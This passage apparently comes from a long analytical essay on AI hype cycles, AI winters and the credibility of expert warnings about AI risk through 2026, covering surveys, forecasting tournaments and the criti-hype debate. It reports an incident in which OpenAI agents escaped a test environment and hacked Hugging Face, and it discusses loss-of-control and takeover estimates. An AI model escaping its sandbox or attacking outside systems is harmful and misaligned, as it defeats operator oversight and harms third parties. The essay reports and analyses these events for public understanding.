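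Many histories say that the report started a first "AI winter", a period from 1974 to 1980 when disappointment reduced funding and interest. Haigh disputes this. He found that the main American association for AI researchers had 1,241 members when the report came out and 3,500 by mid-1978. Joining an association takes little commitment, and membership is weak evidence about grants, so some researchers may still have lost funding. The elite American laboratories did face tighter conditions, mainly because Congress had restricted military research funds to projects with a military purpose. But the field as a whole was growing. Haigh suggests that people at those laboratories, who gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs, described their own bad decade as if the whole field had shared it.

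### Expert systems and the AI winter

The slump at the end of the 1980s is much better documented. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) describes how it followed a boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. Engineers interviewed the specialist, wrote down hundreds of if-then rules, ran the program on test cases, and corrected the rules that produced mistakes. The most famous commercial example checked orders for the computer maker DEC, which said this and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

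A warning about Japanese competition helped bring in public money for AI. After Japan announced its Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer, the Stanford professor Edward Feigenbaum, who had co-founded three AI companies, campaigned to convince Americans that they would lose the computer industry as they had lost television manufacturing. In 1983 ARPA, by then called DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised Congress military products such as self-driving vehicles. Britain and the European Community started programs of their own.

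In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale told an AI conference that he felt "deep unease" about expectations for the field. He described a worst case in which autonomous vehicles failed, Japan gave up, companies collapsed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the word AI. Some people already called this an AI winter, after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. McDermott thought it unlikely, but much of what he described had happened by the end of the decade. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Customers found that programs meant to replace experts needed other experts to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC employed 59 people to maintain its own.

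His warning is one of the better forecasts in AI's history, and he made it at the height of the boom, when he had little to gain from it. But it did not stop the boom, and nobody has shown that it changed any funder's decision.

### What the winters taught researchers

Many researchers responded to the slump by avoiding the name AI. Work on neural networks continued under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Haigh argues in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI became more interesting after people stopped caring about it. Researchers who lived through the slump had reason to think that a large claim would eventually cost them their funding, even if it helped at first.

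Galanos (2023) found limits to that lesson in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on interviews between 2017 and 2019 with 25 specialists in Britain, most of them academics. They feared that hype would harm their research by leading people to expect, or fear, more than they could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. Researchers may therefore distrust other people's large claims while regularly making somewhat smaller ones themselves. Galanos did not interview people at the big technology companies, where incentives differ.

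Galanos also thinks the word "winter" is misleading, because it suggests that disappointment returns like a season. In his view, hype moves from one group to another, and technical work continues while the public's attention is elsewhere. A researcher who expects winters may therefore assume that every boom will end in collapse, whatever the evidence.

The history of neural networks, by contrast, suggests that a confident dismissal can be as wrong as a confident promise. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks through the years when most of the field had dismissed them, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for that work. He is now among the most prominent people warning about AI. His experience may have made him quicker to believe in a technology that others doubt, but his success does not show that he is right about the danger.

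### GPT-2 and the alarm of 2023

Neural networks began to win image recognition competitions in 2012, and money returned to the field. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Newspapers reported that OpenAI considered the program too dangerous to publish, and many academics objected that the company was seeking publicity while preventing others from checking its claims. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two researchers at Brown University had published a model of the same size.

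Skeptics have since cited GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI had not said when misuse would occur and had asked for time to observe, much as the biologists did in 1974. The misuse it described became common a few years later, with more capable models. The warning was therefore more early than wrong, but GPT-2 itself was a poor example of the danger.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found in *Disappointment or hype?* that the number of articles about AI in three leading American newspapers rose from 2016, peaked in 2019 and then fell. They also studied 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022 closely and found that the tone was generally cautious, but more positive when the only people quoted were developing or selling the AI in question. A few commentators in the early 2020s thought another AI winter might be coming. Coverage surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

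In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No major company announced a pause, and Musk founded his own AI company that year. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the signatories included Hinton, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

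Dismissals came quickly. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues replied that the March letter distracted people from the harm AI companies were already doing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". Neither objection depended on a failed prediction, because no predicted date had passed yet.

Governments acted within months, faster than after any earlier warning about AI. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. In November, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test models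 and study their dangers. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British institute, and Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the American one.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023, so a public warning of extinction signed by the companies' own leaders did not deter investors. The investments aren't evidence that the warnings attracted money, since ChatGPT had given investors a product with a huge number of users.

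### The turn against safety in 2025

The political mood changed before any prediction from 2023 had clearly failed. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophes. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". France announced €109 billion of investment at the summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.

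Days later Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names signaled a change of priorities, but both bodies kept testing models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks.

Until GPT-5's disappointing launch in August 2025, people who dismissed alarm about AI had lacked an example of a product that fell short of its promise. The White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan used the launch to support their case within days, and critics used it against *AI 2027*, a scenario from that April in which AI systems soon take over AI research. But the launch had discredited only one company's advertising in one month, and no AI winter followed. AI improved sharply from late 2025 and investors rewarded the progress,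 according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a September 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

### Warnings from inside the companies in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies believed AI research could be close to being automated, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Since no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace progress. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

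The employees' request was milder than the one in March 2023, when the signatories, most of whom worked outside the leading companies, wanted an immediate pause. The employees asked for the ability to slow down later and did not say when any harm might occur. Some were more emphatic in their personal comments. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years testing AI capabilities at Google, wrote that the recent pace "has been a shock", and Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

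That month AI agents from OpenAI, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the company's test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Jerusalem Post dates the public's growing alarm to this incident. Investigators could examine it, unlike a predicted extinction. It showed that agents could escape a test and attack a real company, which bears directly on warnings about losing control, but not that present systems could resist a determined effort to shut them down.

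Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had helped build the systems he was warning about, and he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". The next day he told CNN that the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent frightened him more than what models could already do.

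Many of his peers agreed in public. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their replies, including one from Evan Hubinger, who admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. His colleague Anna Wang said she had encountered the same fears at Google DeepMind. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Later that month, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind, in which Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving, by then chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, gave humanity about even odds of survival and called for an immediate pause.

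| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans | Actions over the next 2 to 10 years decide |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Very near term |

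These estimates are less alike than they look. People could lose control of AI without going extinct, and Nanda's figure has no deadline while Hubinger's does. Irving wrote that he was "not claiming precision" and that his 50% reflected unresolved basic disagreements. Christiano's phrase, which Chivers reported, includes no number to check later. In 2023 he had put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, but we cannot tell from the phrase how far he had moved. The four are not independent witnesses, since they belong to a small community whose members have read one another for years. Zeteo chose people because they were alarmed, so its list cannot show how common the view is among AI staff. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, said he did not know his own probability of extinction, though he found the pace terrifying.

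The same month, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "pace the frontier", and Altman quickly agreed. Both companies also released new models in September, although OpenAI said it was holding back a more powerful one. Irving was unimpressed and summed up the companies' policy as "don't speed up a lot". He thought they exaggerated how much each needed the others to agree, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should simply slow down. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) expected an agreement to be even harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

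### Rising capability and the charge of hype

Marcus dismissed the September warnings within two days, and others suspected a sales pitch. Coxon had expected this and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said that he and his colleagues were simply scared. This exchange departs from the cycle described at the start, because the alarm did not follow a lull in which people had forgotten the last one, and no missed date or failed product came before the dismissal. Capability was still rising. In *Pacing the Frontier*, Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote that AI agents could now find and exploit weaknesses in real software, and Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that AI was also "making frontier math breakthroughs".

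Events have refuted the claim, which some people still make, that AI does not work or has stopped progressing. Marcus instead doubts that more capable AI will lead to extinction, and no breakthrough in mathematics can settle that. The word "hype" blurs the two positions, so someone who uses it to reject the forecast of extinction can leave the impression that the technology itself is a fraud.

Part of the reason may be that judgments of hype go out of date quickly. Bareis' study of fear and excitement about chatbots appeared in 2026 but covers newspaper articles only up to August 2024. A study by Vicsek and her colleagues, published the same year, is about coverage from before ChatGPT. Both may be accurate about their periods, but they are evidence about much weaker systems than the models of late 2026. Memory may also matter. People who remember expert systems, or Altman's boast about GPT-5,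 have good reasons to discount a company's promises, but those reasons aren't evidence of what the latest model can do.

The alarm has produced bills in Congress but so far no law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would give a regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Only 13 months passed between the launch of GPT-5 and Coxon's resignation, so the political mood could change again before those measures took effect.

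## Do the warnings serve the companies that give them?

Critics who called the September 2026 warnings a sales pitch were alleging criti-hype, a word that first meant something slightly different. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, introduced it in a 2021 online essay about technology's critics. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), an article on regulating AI products that cannot do what their sellers claim, defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" around its target. For example, a critic who warns that an advertising system can control people's minds has accepted the company's claim that the system works.

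Vinsel had used the word for credulous critics, but by 2026 campaigners were applying it to the companies' own warnings. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, describes criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, suggests more mildly that alarm "might even become a kind of salesmanship", because a technology that could end civilization must be very powerful. Marcus thinks a decade of such talk has made the leading AI companies richer, with venture capitalists adding billions after each warning.

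These writers agree less than they seem to. Jones calls the warnings self-promotion in disguise, but Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, and Marcus sees good reason to believe some people at the companies are sincere. Their argument combines three claims: that the warners are insincere, that the warnings benefit the companies whatever the motive, and that the warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Each can be true without the others and needs different evidence.

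### Do the warners mean it?

Coxon's assurance that his post was not a marketing stunt is weak evidence, since a marketer would say the same. Sacrifices that a pretender would avoid are stronger evidence. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Warnings about AI are also older than the products they supposedly advertise. Wiener published his in 1960, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT.

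Resignations show what the people who left believe, but they are weaker evidence of what those who stayed believe. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) defends Elon Musk against the accusation that his warnings are marketing by pointing out that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made that accusation. That is a small sum for Musk, and he now owns an AI company, so the gift shows only that he was worried at the time.

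The best test of a company's sincerity so far is Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to move the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from that month to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to work such as alignment. The company promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve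 later ones.

People who share Amodei's fears were mostly unimpressed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it while AI was speeding up AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. Researchers would meanwhile keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the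 frontier*, compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

These estimates measure how much the delay helps the world, not how much it costs Anthropic. A six-week delay to a flagship product could lose a company many customers in a close race and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Investors did not seem to expect a large loss. Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, although a single morning's price also reflects other news and Amodei could not have counted on the rise.

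Amodei's stated views would also lead one to expect a small delay. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland wants companies to pause research as soon as possible and the United States to negotiate a slowdown with China. They disagree about strategy, and Amodei's choice does not show that he is lying about the danger.

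In June 2026 the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa dismissed an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown, saying that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead" (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The November decision is modest evidence against that claim. OpenAI's pause in training that summer is weaker evidence of sincerity, because it followed the Hugging Face break-in, and any company might stop to repair its security. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Outsiders could then check a company's restraint without having to guess whether its leaders are sincere.

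### Who gains from the warnings?

A sincere warning can still make money for the person who gives it. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes how warnings could do this by making a product seem sophisticated, giving executives influence over the rules, and encouraging investors and governments to race for the most powerful systems.

Investment did rise along with the warnings. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that the warnings caused the increase. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted investors, and that the rush to build more such systems then alarmed people. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter, so this team is not neutral either. Still, Marcus's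 claim needs a comparison of what companies raised after warnings with what they raised after successful products, and he offers none. Kahn (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, which could attract investors without any warnings.

A better argument is that a company gains from looking more careful than its rivals. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic has built a story about safety that strengthens its market position, partly by setting limits on military use of its models. Amodei openly acknowledges the connection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that Anthropic has always tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". A company could profit from such a reputation whether it was careful or only looked careful, so we can't infer from the profit which is true of Anthropic.

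Warnings can also cost a company money. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. They also cite whistleblowers who complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024 that OpenAI's contracts kept employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. A company would have no reason to impose such restrictions if it profited from every warning.

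The companies may also benefit from regulation. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* argues that belief in superintelligence leads to rules that favor the industry, and that Altman promoted that belief for this reason once politicians began to discuss regulating ChatGPT. Jones suspects the companies of wanting laws that smaller rivals can't afford to obey. David Sacks attacked Amodei from the other direction in August 2026, accusing him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licenses.

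Companies' requests to legislators are better evidence than either side's suspicions. When California considered a bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024, OpenAI opposed it, although Altman had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. Anthropic suggested amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic's bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not have required the companies' evaluators to have a license. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not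 precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

In an essay six weeks later, Amodei asked for stricter rules on the points the advocates had criticized. He proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, and its training or use inside a company, through an administrative process. Lifland supported the testing and also the power to block, though with reservations about how officials would judge the risks.

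The leaked bill is the strongest evidence that Anthropic's private requests were milder than its public warnings. The November essay may reflect a change of position caused by the backlash, or the bill may have been an opening offer to a reluctant Congress. The next test is whether Anthropic's lobbyists ask for the stronger rules. Even if they do, the company's motive would remain unclear, because a speed limit on every company would also protect Anthropic from rivals that did not slow down.

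### Do they crowd out present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, thinks that talk of extinction may conveniently draw attention away from dangers such as fraud, whether or not anyone intends it to.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with another 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits,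 and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not tone.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause existential and immediate harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely these harms were and how large their impact would be. The table shows the average effect of the headlines about existential risk. The last column gives the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many comparisons made.

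| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
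| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the warnings distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the rating of impact in the second experiment did, by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The third experiment did not repeat the result, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than a catastrophe.

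The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, and years of coverage might affect people differently. The experiments also could not measure what happens inside governments, newspapers and foundations, where budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether the warnings shift funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

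Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argue that attention given to one possible future must be taken from something else. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none discussed the chips, money, data centers or politics that AI depends on. Most treated AI as an agent that develops by itself, and many gave numerical probabilities that, in the reviewers' view, looked more objective than they were. They conclude that policymakers should give less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to structural matters, such as who owns the infrastructure.

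The review supports its criticism of the papers better than its claim about policy. It did not measure what any government neglected. According to the review, Silicon Valley's ties to Vice President Vance helped move existential risk to the center of American policymaking, but Vance mocked concern about safety in his Paris speech. The search covered two databases and ended in September 2024, and the reviewers acknowledge that critics of the idea seem to publish elsewhere. Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence against the claim that concern about existential risk distracts governments from other harms. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes in the same season that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks, and Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud as well as the largest models.

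Imagining a rebellious machine may distract people from asking what the company did wrong, even if the supply of attention is not fixed. After the Hugging Face break-in, many reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The advice to study who owns and runs these systems is therefore useful even to someone who fears extinction, because any model that escaped would have been running in a data center that someone controlled.

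### What a motive can show

A motive affects how much we learn from a warning. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a danger is real, after a warning, are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

(chance of the warning if the danger is real) ÷ (chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we give the danger a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. If warnings are profitable, a company might issue one 90% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it isn't. A warning is then 1.125 times as likely when the danger is real, so it raises our estimate only to about 11%. If warnings are costly, the chances might be 60% and 10%. A warning is then 6 times as likely when the danger is real, and our estimate rises to 40%.

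In the worst case, a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so an initial estimate of 10% stays at 10%. A selfish motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it can't make the danger less likely than it was before the warning. Someone who concludes that a warning is false because the company profits from it has made a mistake, and would still have to answer the same argument from a person with nothing to sell.

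Coxon's resignation shows that his fear is sincere, but he could still be mistaken. People other than company leaders also have something to gain. Marcus estimates that groups warning of catastrophe have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars, and Ball notes that predictions of doom or utopia get more clicks than sober accounts of a useful tool.

It helps to ask how much a statement could hurt the person who makes it, and whether that person is in a position to know. A prediction that some future AI may be dangerously powerful does a company little harm and may flatter it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, by contrast, embarrassed his employer and concerned work that he leads.

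## Have AI experts predicted too much or too little?

Experts have predicted both too much and too little. The most famous early forecasts put human-level AI decades too early, but most forecasts made since 2022 about the next few years have underestimated AI progress.

### Early predictions

In 1960 Herbert Simon wrongly forecast that machines would soon take over any human function in an organization. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, almost thirty years after their deadline.

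Skeptics made mistakes too. That summer an astrophysicist told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, a board game with far more possible moves than chess. A computer did so 19 years later.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the predictions gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away is near enough to interest people but too distant to embarrass the person who gave it.

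Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates looked no different from other people's. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, later found that this comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. Even after this correction, *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, a Breezy Scroll article about a later survey, cited 2012 research, apparently by Armstrong and Sotala, as showing that experts predict AI no better than the public.

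### What AI researchers expect

Collections of published predictions leave out people who never published one. Grace and her colleagues instead surveyed every researcher they could reach who had recently published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

The main survey question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person matches three probabilities to three dates, and the organizers fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2061 in the 2016 survey and in 2060 in the 2022 survey, so researchers were not just keeping human-level AI a fixed number of years away. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the 2023 date was 2047. Yet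 forecasts for 32 specific tasks included in both of those surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

Changing the wording of the question moved the forecast much more than the year of ChatGPT did. The organizers asked other participants when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the 2023 answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for every task, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The participants asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of difficulties. The form of the question also mattered. People asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away, while people asked for the chance by certain years gave answers that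 implied a date 34 years away. A journalist could therefore truthfully report that AI researchers expect human-level AI around 2040 or in the next century, depending on the question.

Forecasts for one difficult milestone already look much too late. The Millennium Prize problems are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a problem of this kind within 27 years, or by about 2050. The median forecast from the 2024 respondents was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

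Their estimates of catastrophe are harder to interpret. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A different random group estimated the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so its probability cannot exceed the total for all causes. A third version, limited to the next 100 years, again produced a median of 5%. The averages were higher, from 14% to 19%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

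In a more extreme case cited by Grace and her colleagues, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how Ezra Karger and others asked the question. People who had first seen the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than most graduates, but the survey's 5% is still better evidence of how many of them take the danger seriously than of how large the danger is.

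### Who answers the surveys?

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey took part, and critics suspect that those worried about AI were more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI researchers, read the questions and declined because many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored the invitation and thought other busy people would too, leaving more junior researchers to respond. She also objected that AI Impacts had not invited people from the main AI ethics conferences. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about extinction from AI.

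Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and that most people who accepted it received $50. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit when extinction came up. She also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This group was unlikely to have joined out of concern, and its median was also 5%.

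Mitchell was right that senior researchers answered less often. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But among those who did, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was somewhat lower, at 48%, among respondents with at least 20 years in their field.

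In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano estimated how much a biased sample could affect the results. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be about 20%.

Skeptics who deliberately skipped the survey are probably too few to overturn the result. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents declined because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, about 53% of everyone contacted would still give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The second assumption is unproven, but the bias would have to be considerably worse than the poll suggests to bring the median below 5%.

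Dietterich made a better objection, which a higher response rate would not resolve. He doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Grace and her colleagues largely accept this, writing that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among AI researchers.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, made up of superforecasters, who have a record of accurate prediction, and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They made forecasts and tried, mostly without success, to change one another's minds about humanity's long-term risks. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares them with the forecasts.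 The table shows the probability that each group gave to what AI achieved.

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

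All four forecasts erred in the same direction, but the errors aren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise every score at once. They are better counted as one big error about how quickly these models would improve.

The participants overestimated progress in two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually removed. So the low AI forecasts did not come from a general habit of expecting little change.

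Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the recent trend would continue. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that never happened or quantities that change slowly, so their success doesn't mean that extrapolating the trend would have predicted the olympiad gold.

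### Forecasts since 2025

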